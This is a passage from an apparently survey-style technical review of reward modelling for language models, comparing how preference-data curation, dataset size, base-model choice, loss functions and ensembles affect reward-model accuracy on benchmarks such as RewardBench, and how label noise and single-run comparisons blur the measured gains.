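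The team also dropped the straightforward safety pairs, because an early version of their reward model already ordered most of them correctly, and turned to adversarial prompts, which are written to mislead a model. Training on all the adversarial pairs harmed general performance more than it helped safety, so they kept only the ones that the early model already ordered correctly. Focal loss, by contrast, gives more weight to pairs that the model gets wrong. The team did not test the selection steps separately, so it is unclear which of them mattered.

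### Curating 26 million pairs

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million of them after checking the labels in two stages.

The first stage had eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote notes on the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, which qualities the user wanted, and how to judge the responses. Annotators used these notes to label a small set of pairs. They had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves.

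The team then tested their current reward model on these human-labelled pairs and retrieved similar unverified pairs, taking more where the model did worse. For each pair where the model gave the human choice a probability p of 0.5 or less, they retrieved eight. Otherwise they retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is three pairs for p = 0.7. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

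The second stage involved no people. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's existing label, the pair stayed in the dataset without further checks. Language models judged the rest. The team also trained a "gold" reward model on the human-verified pairs alone. A pair passed this check if the gold model and either the language models or the best reward model agreed with the existing label. As with ensembles, agreement checks can't remove a bias that the models share.

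The first two columns of scores are for the same base model and loss. The 77,000 pairs are a later version of the original Skywork selection.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B, 77,000 pairs | Llama-3.1-8B, 26 million pairs | Qwen3-8B, 26 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.1 | 96.4 | 93.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | 71.8 | 84.1 | 78.2 |
| PPE Preference | 62.2 | 77.3 | 70.6 |
| PPE Correctness | 62.5 | 83.4 | 75.1 |
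| RMB | 66.6 | 86.4 | 81.2 |
| RM-Bench | 64.7 | 92.8 | 82.6 |
| JudgeBench | 62.9 | 80.0 | 73.4 |
| Average | 69.1 | 85.8 | 79.3 |

(PPE Preference uses votes from users of a public chatbot comparison site, PPE Correctness uses tasks with known answers, and RMB uses real user prompts with a language model as judge.)

The average rose by 16.7 points, but the RewardBench score rose by only 3.3 because it was already close to the maximum. The training settings also changed between the two models, but they seem unlikely to explain a 16.7-point gain in the average.

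In ablations on an earlier mixture of 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial reward model, but accuracy kept rising as curated pairs were added. After training on about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8 percent of the mixture, the 8-billion-parameter model scored higher on the average of six benchmarks than the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters. Reversing the labels of pairs rejected during curation and adding them to the final 26 million pairs raised the average from 85.8 to 88.6.

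Another set of ablations compared human and language-model checks of the labels, starting from a reward model that scored 71.0 on average. Filtering new pairs with language models alone added 0.1 points. Human curation added 2.3, and combining it with language models that saw similar human-labelled examples brought the gain to 3.2.

Liu and colleagues' comparison of annotation methods suggests that the tools matter at least as much as human curation, which they conclude is crucial. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, the gain was 0.4 points. It rose to 1.1 with the written notes and to 3.2 with the full protocol and its tools. The team used three different subsets of pairs for these tests, and reward models trained on them beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 from unaided annotators is too small to interpret.

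### When more pairs help

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, found that larger datasets often improve reward models little. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on growing portions of four public datasets. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset usually rose with dataset size, by 2.4 to 4.7 percent per doubling on the best dataset, and the larger base models gained less. On RewardBench, more pairs often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. In one comparison, 10,000 pairs from the safety dataset SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

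Shen and colleagues also reversed some labels at random and reported that accuracy stayed high until 30 to 40 percent were wrong, though their table shows some loss before that point. With 30 percent reversed, models kept 79 to 95 percent of their peak accuracy. A model with a peak accuracy of 70 percent that kept only 79 percent of it would fall to 55 percent, close to guessing. The errors that curation removes may do more harm than random ones, which partly cancel out.

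Zhang and colleagues compared datasets for their image and text reward model by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on each separately. The table shows six of the eleven datasets, with accuracy in percent on two image benchmarks and an average for two text benchmarks.

| Dataset | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Text average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Reward (images) | 200,000 | 75.6 | 89.4 | 71.2 |
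| MMPR (images) | 2 million | 78.7 | 64.1 | 64.7 |
| Omni-Align (images) | 120,000 | 46.0 | 61.8 | 60.3 |
| SHP (text) | 348,000 | 35.9 | 68.2 | 61.8 |
| UltraFeedback, all pairs (text) | 300,000 | 57.1 | 82.3 | 75.3 |
| UltraFeedback, widest score differences (text) | 63,000 | 56.1 | 82.3 | 76.9 |

In these comparisons, a dataset's size was a poor guide to its usefulness. MMPR has ten times as many pairs as R1-Reward, but training on it gave much worse results on two of the three measures. Training on SHP, which consists of Reddit answers, left the model scoring well below chance on VL-RewardBench. The fifth of UltraFeedback's pairs with the widest score differences worked about as well as the full set. Zhang and colleagues also found that adding image data to the text data did not improve text scores. Text data did help on image tasks, mainly in safety and mathematics.

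More data did help in the training experiments in RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models with the plain loss, using 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o labelled for the Tulu 3 language models, the 80,000 Skywork pairs, or both. The table gives the best RewardBench 2 average for each combination. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning (RL) are successive stages in the training of Tulu 3.

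| Base model | Tulu pairs | Skywork pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, after SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after RL | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |

Combining the Tulu and Skywork datasets beat the better one alone by 1.5 to 8.8 points, and using only part of either dataset lowered the scores. The two datasets complement each other, since training on the Tulu pairs gave scores 8 to 13 points higher on factuality, while training on the Skywork pairs gave scores 5 to 9 points higher on safety. The 8.8-point gain for Qwen looks less general, because more than half of it comes from the small ties domain.

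A second pass through the same pairs changed the average score by between −2.7 and +3.5 points, depending on the learning rate and the data, and scores were always lower after a third pass than after the second. The learning rate mattered more than the number of passes. After two passes through the Tulu pairs, the Tulu SFT model scored 63.5 with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 52.9 with 2 × 10⁻⁵. Scores differed by 0.9 and 1.0 points within two pairs of runs that had identical listed settings, so differences of about one point may be chance.

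### Training on unlabelled web text

A reward model can also learn something from text without any preference labels. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, cut web pages about mathematics into a 512-token opening and a 1,024-token continuation. The true continuation counts as the chosen response, and the continuations of all the other openings in the batch count as rejected. For a batch of B texts, the loss for opening i is the Bradley-Terry loss averaged over the B − 1 wrong continuations:

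loss_i = −(1/(B − 1)) × Σ_{j≠i} log σ(r_ii − r_ij),

where r_ij is the score of continuation j after opening i. A batch of 32 texts therefore yields 992 comparisons. The team also added a centring penalty on the squared scores.

Training on 11 million tokens raised the RewardBench 2 score of Llama-3.2-3B by up to 7.7 points, and its mathematics score by up to 16.1. These are the highest gains reached at any point during training, so they somewhat overstate the gain at a typical checkpoint. The quality of the text and the difficulty of the comparisons both mattered. Training on a second collection of mathematical web pages raised the score by 5.3 points. With a batch size of 8 instead of 32, the gain was only 1.0. Cutting texts only between sentences reduced the gain to 0.8. The team thinks this happened because their method for doing so filled batches with unrelated passages, which made the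 wrong continuations too easy to recognise.

The final scores are still low. Llama-3.2-3B reached 36.2, where guessing gives 25. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 57.0, compared with 63.7 to 73.3 for the same base model in Malik and colleagues' experiments with labelled pairs. However, Fan and colleagues used far less text. Their 11 million tokens would make only about 9,600 pairs at the average length of the original Skywork pairs. The experiment shows that labels are not the only source of useful training signal, but it does not show whether web text could match labelled pairs at a larger scale.

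### When training data resemble the test

Some of the gains from data may come from training pairs that resemble the benchmark, most obviously by sharing its prompts. The maintainers of RewardBench warned Liu and colleagues that about 5,000 prompts in one Magpie dataset might overlap with the benchmark. They suspected that the Llama model that wrote the dataset had been trained on those prompts. Liu and colleagues removed the affected pairs and retrained both models.

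Retraining without the prompts that overlapped with RewardBench raised the smaller model's score on that benchmark by 0.6 points and the larger model's by 0.5. A model can't learn from a shared prompt alone which of the benchmark's responses is better, which may explain why the scores didn't fall as they normally would. Preference 700K has nearly three times as many overlapping prompts, yet it led to the lowest scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that the removed pairs expressed preferences unlike those that RewardBench tests. The retraining also introduced early stopping on a validation set, so the removal was not the only change.

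On RewardBench 2, the retrained models scored lower than the originals (71.8 against 73.1, and 75.3 against 75.8), which fits their suggestion. All four differences could be due to chance, but together they give no reason to think that removing the pairs made the reward models better in general.

Similarity in the type of pair or the source of the labels is harder to detect. The original 27-billion-parameter Skywork model led Wang and colleagues' best reward model by 5.7 points on Chat Hard. Wang and colleagues compared the two models on each of its six parts and classified the parts by whether people or GPT-4 had decided which response was better.

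| Part of Chat Hard | Labels from | Pairs | Wang and colleagues' model (%) | Skywork model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, manual | People | 46 | 76.1 | 78.3 |
| LLMBar, neighbor | People | 134 | 88.8 | 89.6 |
| LLMBar, natural | People | 100 | 95.0 | 96.0 |
| LLMBar, GPTInst | GPT-4 | 92 | 87.0 | 97.8 |
| LLMBar, GPTOut | GPT-4 | 47 | 72.3 | 91.5 |
| MT-Bench, hard | GPT-4 | 37 | 75.7 | 86.5 |

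Skywork leads by 10.8 to 19.2 points on the parts labelled by GPT-4 and by at most 2.2 points on the others. It gets 26 more pairs right in total, 23 of them labelled by GPT-4. Those 23 pairs add about 1.3 points to the overall RewardBench average, as much as the 27-billion-parameter model gained from the selection of 80,000 pairs.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the Skywork model learned GPT-4's judgements from OffsetBias, one of its seven datasets. The selection raised OffsetBias from about 2 to about 10 percent of the training pairs. But GPT-4's labels can't be the whole explanation, because they are also common in Preference 700K, which led to the worst Chat Hard scores. The type of pair may matter more, since OffsetBias contains rejected responses that look well written but have specific errors, and Chat Hard also contains many polished answers that miss the point.

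Malik and colleagues' results agree. All five base models scored higher on average with the Skywork pairs than with the Tulu pairs, by 0.8 to 4.0 points. The advantage depends on the focus domain, where the rejected responses answer a slightly different question, a design borrowed from LLMBar. Without that domain, the difference ranges from 1.9 points in favour of the Tulu pairs to 1.5 in favour of the Skywork pairs. Recognising off-topic answers is useful, but a developer who cares more about factual accuracy would do better with the Tulu pairs. The Skywork selection still matched a dataset more than three times its size on the other five domains.

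The gains from the 26 million curated pairs are much broader, and similarity to one type of test pair can't explain them. On RewardBench 2, where most prompts are new, the 8-billion-parameter model beats the original Skywork model of the same size by 15 points on factuality, 24 on precise instruction following and 15 on mathematics, but only 2 on focus.

With a further filtered set of 66,000 pairs, Liu and colleagues reached RewardBench scores of 94.9 and 96.3, and another 20,000 pairs raised these to 95.5 and 96.8. They did not release the models, partly because they could not tell whether the scores reflected overfitting or better rewards.

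### Choosing a base model

The base model can matter as much as the data. Reward models trained on the combined Tulu and Skywork pairs scored 64.9 on RewardBench 2 when built from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, 68.2 to 68.7 when built from versions that had been through the Tulu training stages, and 72.8 when built from Meta's instruction-tuned version. All of these start from the same pretrained network, so the 7.9-point range comes only from later training. Qwen2.5-7B also gained 5.1 points from instruction tuning.

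Reward models tend to inherit the strengths of their base models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is good at mathematics, and the reward model built from it scored 71.6 on mathematics, compared with 69.9 for one built from the 70-billion-parameter Llama. But the ranking of base models also depends on the data. Qwen2.5 scored slightly higher than Llama-3.1-8B with the combined pairs, but 5.7 points lower with the Tulu pairs alone. With the 26 million curated pairs, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.5 points higher than the newer Qwen3-8B on the seven-benchmark average.

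Larger base models usually help, but often by less than the extra compute would suggest. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the average RewardBench 2 score by 3.3 points for Llama and 4.0 for Tulu. The larger Llama model did worse than the smaller one on focus, safety and precise instruction following. Malik and colleagues tried fewer settings for the larger models, so a longer search might have widened the gap. The Tulu model with 70 billion parameters scored 72.2, slightly below the Llama model with 8 billion.

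Among the Skywork-V2 models, the average score for Qwen3 rose from 70.9 with 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2 with 1.7 billion, 77.8 with 4 billion and 79.3 with 8 billion, with a smaller gain at each step. With Llama, going from 3 to 8 billion parameters raised the average by 8.7 points. Better data can also make up for a large difference in size. The Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model by 1.4 points on average, though not on either RewardBench test.

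In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, model family mattered more than size on images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 8.1 points higher than InternVL3-8B, while increasing InternVL3 from 2 to 8 billion parameters added only 0.8 points. On text, InternVL3-8B scored 13.8 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the same increase in InternVL3's size added 6.1 points. Wang and colleagues chose Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct over Nemotron 4, which is almost five times as large, because Llama made a better reward model in their early tests.

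### All four kinds of change in one table

The table lists these results alongside those for losses and ensembles. A positive number means the change helped, and two numbers separated by a comma are for two base models or starting points.

| Kind | Change | Source | Benchmark | Difference (points) | Runs per result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 80,000 selected pairs instead of 700,000 public ones | Liu and colleagues (2024) | RewardBench | +5.6, +5.7 | 1 |
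| Data | 80,000 pairs selected from 378,000 | Liu and colleagues (2024) | RewardBench | +0.7, +1.2 | 1 |
| Data | 26 million curated pairs instead of 77,000 | Liu and colleagues (2025) | RewardBench | +3.3 | 1 |
| Data | 26 million curated pairs instead of 77,000 | Liu and colleagues (2025) | Average of seven | +16.7 | 1 |
| Data | Two datasets instead of the better one | Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2 | +1.5 to +8.8 | Best of several |
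| Data | Web text instead of no training | Fan and colleagues | RewardBench 2 | +7.7 | 1, best checkpoint |
| Base model | Instruction-tuned instead of pretrained | Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2 | +5.1, +7.9 | Best of several |
| Base model | Llama-3.1-8B instead of Qwen3-8B | Liu and colleagues (2025) | Average of seven | +6.5 | 1 |
| Base model | 70 billion parameters instead of 8 billion | Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2 | +3.3, +4.0 | Best of several |
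| Base model | 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion | Zhang and colleagues | Images; text | +0.9; +6.1 | 1 |
| Loss | Seven alternatives to the plain loss | Liu and colleagues (2024) | RewardBench | −6.2 to −0.1 | 1 |
| Loss | Margin loss | Wang and colleagues | RewardBench | 0.0, +0.3 | 1, best checkpoint |
| Loss | Scaled loss | Wang and colleagues | RewardBench | +1.2, +1.0 | 1, best checkpoint |
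| Loss | Act-Adaptive Margin | Fang and colleagues | RewardBench | +3.1 | 1 |
| Loss | NormBT | Xie and colleagues | RewardBench | +1.5 | 5 |
| Ensemble | Average of two base models instead of the better one | Zhang and colleagues | Images; text | +1.6; −0.4 | 1 |
| Ensemble | Average of two fine-tuning runs | Ramé and colleagues | New summaries | Under +1 | 1 |

The baselines in these rows differ in strength. Preference 700K was a weak starting point for RewardBench, whereas the loss comparisons in the same paper started with data that already gave a score of 93.8. Selecting 80,000 pairs from an already good set gained about as much as the scaled loss did. Few results come from repeated runs, and two single runs on RewardBench could differ by nearly two points by chance. This matters less for the largest data and base-model differences, which are well beyond that.

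Changing the loss also takes less work than collecting data. It needs a few lines of code, whereas the 26 million pairs required human annotators, several language models and eight rounds of training. A small gain from a loss could therefore still be worthwhile if it carried over to other tests. Liu and colleagues compared published variants of their earlier 27-billion-parameter model with the original, and all those with a modified loss had a lower average across benchmarks. One variant, LDL-Reward, scored 0.7 points higher than the original on RewardBench but 2.8 points lower on RewardBench 2. They caution that the finding applies only to this family of models.

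## Why gains from losses and ensembles stay small

A new loss or an ensemble usually changes accuracy by at most a point or two, while better data can change it by much more. There are four plausible explanations: many losses lead to the same ranking of responses, wrong labels hide part of any gain, ensemble members share most of their errors, and large datasets already contain much of the information that ratings of preference strength would add. None explains every result, and the way researchers run and report comparisons makes the true gains hard to measure.

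### Different losses, same ranking

Suppose a share p of annotators prefers response A to response B, and every comparison carries the same margin m. If g is the score of A minus the score of B, the average margin loss is

L(g) = −p log σ(g − m) − (1 − p) log σ(−g − m).

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which requires

p σ(m − g) = (1 − p) σ(m + g).

Writing out the sigmoids turns this into a quadratic equation in exp(g). With R = p/(1 − p), its positive solution is

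exp(g) = [R − 1 + √((R − 1)² + 4R exp(−2m))] / (2 exp(−m)).

For p = 0.75, R is 3. Without a margin, exp(g) is 3, so the best gap is 1.10. With a margin of 1, exp(g) is 5.94, so the best gap is 1.78. The margin widens the gap by about 60 percent, but A scores higher either way.

This holds for any p above one half. At g = 0 the slope of L is −(2p − 1)σ(m), which is negative when the majority prefers A, so the loss falls as the gap increases from zero. Because L is convex, its minimum is at a positive gap. The same argument works for any convex loss that falls as the gap increases from zero, including the hinge and temperature losses. Focal loss isn't convex, but it gives the same order in this example.

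| Loss | Best gap when 75 percent prefer A |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 1.10 |
| Margin, m = 1 | 1.78 |
| Temperature, T = 2 | 2.20 |
| Hinge, m = 1 | 1.00 |
| Margin mean squared error, m = 1 | 0.50 |
| Focal, γ = 2 | 0.41 |

The largest gap is more than five times the smallest, but preference accuracy depends only on the gap's sign. This fits the Skywork comparison, where the top five losses scored within half a point of each other. Only cross-entropy clearly failed there. It scores each response separately, so it isn't a function of the gap.

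Research on direct preference optimization (DPO) and its variants, which need no reward model, has produced a similar result. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared many of these losses using the same training procedure and tuned each one. The alternatives all did about as well as DPO or worse. One of them, SimPO, is a constant-margin loss on the policy's log-probabilities. The largest remaining difference was that losses comparing two responses did better than losses scoring each response alone.

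However, the derivation applies to a model that has unlimited data and can fit every pair separately. NormBT's weights depend only on the pair, so they don't change the best gap, but NormBT still scored about 1.5 points higher than the plain loss across five seeds. With limited training, two losses with the same best ranking can still differ in which pairs the model learns first and how well it learns them.

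### When a strong minority reverses the order

If margins or weights depend on preference strength, the reward model can learn to rank the majority's choice lower. Suppose 60 percent of annotators rate A slightly better and 40 percent rate B much better. Under the scaled loss with weights of 1 and 3, the total weight is 0.6 for A and 1.2 for B. The loss is lowest when A's reward minus B's is log(0.6/1.2), or −0.69, so B ranks higher. A minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with weak ones of up to 75 percent with these weights, and up to 91 percent with weights of 1 and 10.

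The margin loss is more conservative. With margins of 1 and 3, A stays ahead in the same example, and B wins only if A's majority is below about 57 percent. Positive margins cannot overturn a majority of two thirds or more, because the push at a gap of zero is always between 0.5 and 1.

Ranking B first may be right for maximising average satisfaction, but a test labelled by majority vote would count it as an error. Such conflicts may also be rare in the training data. After the filtering in HelpSteer2-Preference, for example, they can arise between similar pairs but rarely within a single pair.

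### How much of the Bradley-Terry model is necessary

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* derives the Bradley-Terry model from assumptions about annotators. Each response has a fixed quality, each annotator perceives it with some personal bias, and the difference between the biases for two responses follows a logistic distribution. Assuming a normal distribution instead gives the Thurstone model, another classical model of comparisons. In both models, annotators are more likely to choose the better response when the difference in quality is larger.

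Sun and colleagues require only this weaker property, that a reward model gets the order right. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also treats Bradley-Terry as one option among several, deriving it as a special case of a model that gives each response a probability distribution over its quality.

The formal guarantee for the weaker property has little bearing on real preference data. It bounds how often a reward model that agrees with noisy annotations also ranks the responses correctly. Under one setting of its constants, a guarantee of at most 75 percent requires the model to match 99.75 percent of the annotations and the annotators to be right at least 97 percent of the time on nearly all pairs. Human annotators agree much less often than that.

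The experiments, which covered more than 12,000 runs, are more informative. Classifiers that scored each response separately handled noisy labels better than Bradley-Terry models did. They also outperformed Bradley-Terry models when the noise level was fixed and both were trained on anywhere from 5,000 to 40,000 labelled pairs.

The Bradley-Terry model does give the gaps between rewards a meaning. Under the paper's assumptions, the learned gaps approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate. But the error bound contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of annotators who prefer one response. This factor is 5.3 when p is 75 percent and 101 when p is 99 percent, so win-or-lose labels are a poor way to estimate the gap between two very unequal responses. Ratings of preference strength could improve that estimate, even if they leave the order of the responses unchanged.

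### Wrong labels in training and testing

A model gets credit on a test pair if it is right and the label is right, or if both are wrong. If a share e of the test labels is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e).

If a fraction e of the labels are wrong, the measured difference in accuracy between two models is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2e. When a quarter of the labels are wrong, a true gain of 2 points is measured as 1 point.

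Shen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people agreed with the collected preferences 76 percent of the time for summaries, and annotators agreed with one another 73 percent of the time for general instructions. If two annotators make independent errors at the same rate e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 73 percent then implies that about 16 percent of labels are wrong, which shrinks a measured gain to 68 percent of its true size. At 76 percent agreement, the measured gain is 72 percent of its true size.

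Wrong labels also make a gain harder to detect. They don't change how many pairs two models order differently, so the sampling error stays the same while the measured gain shrinks. At 73 percent agreement, a test needs about 2.2 times as many pairs to detect the same true gain. These calculations treat every disagreement as a mistake, although some disagreements reflect differences in taste, where neither order is correct.

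Noisy test labels can't fully explain the small gains, because gains are also small on RewardBench, where people can check which response is better. Even if 5 percent of its labels were wrong, a measured gain of 0.5 points would mean a true gain of only 0.56 points.

Random errors in the training labels do less damage than one might expect. If 95 percent of annotators prefer A and someone then flips 30 percent of the labels, A still wins 68 percent of comparisons. The reward gap that minimizes the plain loss falls from 2.94 to 0.75, but A still scores higher. When Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the models' predicted probabilities likewise moved towards 50 percent, while accuracy fell much more slowly. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30 percent of the labels even reduced the calibration error, the average mismatch between predicted and actual frequencies, from 0.183 to 0.086.

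Afsharrad and colleagues replaced a quarter of their strength ratings with random ones, and the RewardBench average matched the result for clean data. The test is milder than it sounds because, with seven possible ratings, this reverses the direction of only about 11 percent of the labels. Still, the plain loss and its relatives seem to average out a good deal of random noise when data are plentiful, which leaves less for a noise-resistant loss to improve.

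Annotators also make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. In a model by Sun and colleagues, annotators order 67.5 percent of pairs correctly at one level of variation between responses, and 84.3 percent when the variation is about three times as wide. The team increased the variation by comparing responses to different prompts. This improved best-of-n results, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar. A gold reward model supplied these labels, and people may find such comparisons harder, but the result suggests that choosing more informative pairs can reduce noise in the labels themselves.

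### Errors that ensemble members share

The repeated runs in *Poolwise* suggest how much averaging can correct. Two runs, each about 67 percent accurate, ordered roughly 16 percent of pairs differently. Each run alone was therefore wrong on about 8 percent of all pairs, and both were wrong on about 25 percent. Averaging their scores can't correct the pairs that both get wrong, which make up about three quarters of each run's errors.

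Disagreement also depends on the task. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* measured how much the score gap between two responses varied across ten reward models trained under identical conditions. The average variance was 2.37 on RewardBench's Chat pairs but only 0.09 (a standard deviation of 0.3) on Reasoning. On Reasoning, averaging can change which response scores higher only where the gap is very small.

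Some shared errors come from the base model. When Malik and colleagues compared rankings of text from Tulu, Llama and Qwen models, reward models ranked text from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models did. This held even when the comparison separated reward models by training data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built from Llama tended to favour words related to agency, such as achievement, and those built from Gemma words related to communion, such as warmth towards others.

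More preference data narrowed this difference, but a clear one remained between two other reward models, one from each family, after training on more than 630,000 preferences. Their training included a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and this term may also have preserved the base model's biases.

Other shared errors come from the preference data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language-model judges for superficial preferences. The models chose the more structured response 89.5 percent of the time and the more verbose one 60.1 percent of the time, and their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 percent of all evaluations. The paper links these biases to patterns in the training data of widely used reward models. Fine-tuning on examples designed to break these patterns reduced the average conflict with human majorities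 by 6.9 percent.

Training each member on a different sample doesn't remove such patterns if every sample contains them. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained 25 reward models from a 1-billion-parameter Llama on different subsets of the same data. One of their datasets, PRISM, contains responses from 21 language models. The reward models learned to favour the styles of the language models that people tended to prefer, and did much worse on unseen pairs where the response from a usually favoured model lost. Averaging the 25 scores would not remove this shortcut.

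Reward models in an ensemble can share more or fewer errors depending on how they are trained. Eisenstein and colleagues found larger gains from varying both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds than from varying the fine-tuning seed alone.

### What more pairs can teach instead

With enough comparisons, a reward model can infer preference strength from how often one kind of response wins. If 95 percent of annotators prefer A to B and 60 percent prefer C to D, the reward gaps that minimize the plain loss are 2.9 and 0.4, even though no one rated preference strength.

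Small datasets leave these gaps uncertain. For a response that wins 75 percent of similar comparisons, the true gap is 1.10, and an estimate from n comparisons has a standard error of about 1/√(0.75 × 0.25 × n). That is 0.73 with 10 comparisons and 0.07 with 1,000. Ratings should therefore help most when similar comparisons are scarce. More comparisons can't fully replace ratings, because if everyone agrees that one response is slightly better, they would show the agreement but not how small the difference in quality is.

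Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling a dataset of summary comparisons raised accuracy by 1.1 points, up to about 65,000 pairs. At that rate, the half-point gain from Llama 2's margin would roughly equal the gain from 37 percent more pairs. The rate surely differs between datasets, but the comparison makes it plausible that a growing dataset could make the margin redundant, as Meta's experience with Llama 3 suggests. No public experiment has isolated this effect by varying both the number of pairs and the use of strength ratings.

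The results from other teams fit this pattern only loosely. Wang and colleagues gained about a point from the scaled loss with fewer than 7,000 pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference, while Xie and colleagues found no consistent gain with 80,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. The difference may come from the amount of data or the quality of the ratings. Xie and colleagues suspect that their margin models overfitted to noisy strength labels.

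Verhoeven and colleagues found evidence for that suspicion. In PRISM, users scored the responses, and the training objective included the difference in scores. This difference strongly predicted how well the reward models did on pairs they had trained on, but barely predicted it on unseen pairs, except at the extremes. The models seem to have memorised the clear cases without learning what makes a response clearly better. Since the unseen pairs came from different users, differences in how people use the rating scale may also have contributed.

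### Single runs, chosen checkpoints and unequal tuning

Most published gains come from a single run of each method, so a small gain is hard to distinguish from luck. If s is the standard deviation between seeds, a comparison needs about 15.7 × (s/δ)² runs per method to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain δ at the usual 5 percent significance level. When s is 1 point, detecting a gain of 1 point takes 16 runs per method and detecting half a point takes 63. When s is 0.5 points, detecting the same gains takes 4 and 16 runs.

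Reinforcement learning can require far more seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculated that confirming a gain of 5 points would take 16 seeds per method, and confirming a gain of 2 points would take about a hundred. Under the formula above, these counts correspond to a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds, several times the standard deviations for reward-model accuracy.

Rankings that change from one base model to the next are a sign of this problem. In the experiments by Afsharrad and colleagues with HelpSteer2, the margin loss beat the scaled loss by 4.5 points on RewardBench with Llama as the base model but trailed it by 5.1 points with Mistral. On RM-Bench, the margin loss was ahead in four of the six settings. The experiments used one seed throughout, so nobody can tell how much of this variation comes from the base models and how much from chance.

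Unequal tuning can favour a new method even when researchers try to be fair. Afsharrad and colleagues tried five learning rates and six penalty weights for their thresholds, and four intervals for updating the thresholds. The published search lists no alternative margins or weights for the older losses. They chose every method's checkpoints by validation accuracy, but for the threshold methods they also excluded checkpoints from periods when the thresholds were changing rapidly. These steps are reasonable in developing a method, but they give the new method more chances to produce a good result.

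Xie and colleagues partly checked earlier claims by searching learning rates extensively for all the Bradley-Terry baselines, including the margin and scaled losses. Neither consistently beat the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues went further, trying at least six values of the main scale parameter and four learning rates for each method. They also added that parameter to ORPO and ASFT, which had originally lacked it, and both improved. Part of the apparent difference between losses therefore came from what researchers could tune.

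Some gains do persist under equal tuning and on new seeds. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) developed a new preference loss for policies, GAPO, on one seed and then compared it with SimPO on three others, keeping all settings fixed. GAPO's win rate was higher by 3.45, 3.46 and 2.29 points. Reporting the development seed separately matters because a method may have been adjusted to suit it. The average gain of 3.1 points has a standard error of about 0.4, although three seeds give only a rough estimate of that error. The result covers only policies trained with one base model.

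### Where larger gains are plausible

Strength-based losses are most likely to help when preference pairs are scarce and the ratings are reliable. An average of several people's ratings is more reliable than a single rating. If the kappa of 0.489 for single ratings in HelpSteer2-Preference measures the reliability of one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 3 × 0.489 / (1 + 2 × 0.489), or 0.74, for the average of three.

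But the same budget could pay for single labels on three times as many pairs. At 1.1 points per doubling, that would add about 1.7 points of accuracy, more than the scaled loss has typically gained. The extra ratings would also correct some labels that favour the worse response, which narrows this advantage. Extra ratings make most sense where new prompts or suitable responses are hard to obtain, as in a specialised field with few experts.

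Both kinds of method have more room to help when training labels are noisy. The separate classifiers tested by Sun and colleagues improved relative to the Bradley-Terry loss as label errors increased, and Coste and colleagues' ensembles had a larger advantage when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Both studies simulated the noise, and systematic human errors would leave less room for improvement.

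The most promising ensembles combine accurate reward models built from different base models. A reward model built from Llama and one built from Gemma have opposite leanings on agency and communion, so averaging them should cancel part of both leanings, which averaging two Llama-based models could not do. Varying the preference data may also help. Malik and colleagues found that reward models trained on the Tulu pairs favoured text from Tulu models more than those trained on the Skywork pairs did. Members trained on the same pairs would probably share this bias, whatever their base model.

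## Whether higher accuracy yields a better-trained policy

Most comparisons of losses and ensembles report only preference accuracy. A gain of one or two points matters to a developer only if it leads to better responses, either through best-of-n sampling or through a policy trained on the scores. More accurate reward models tend to pick better responses in best-of-n sampling. The link is much weaker in reinforcement learning, and in some experiments the more accurate model produced the worse policy.

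### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning in RewardBench 2

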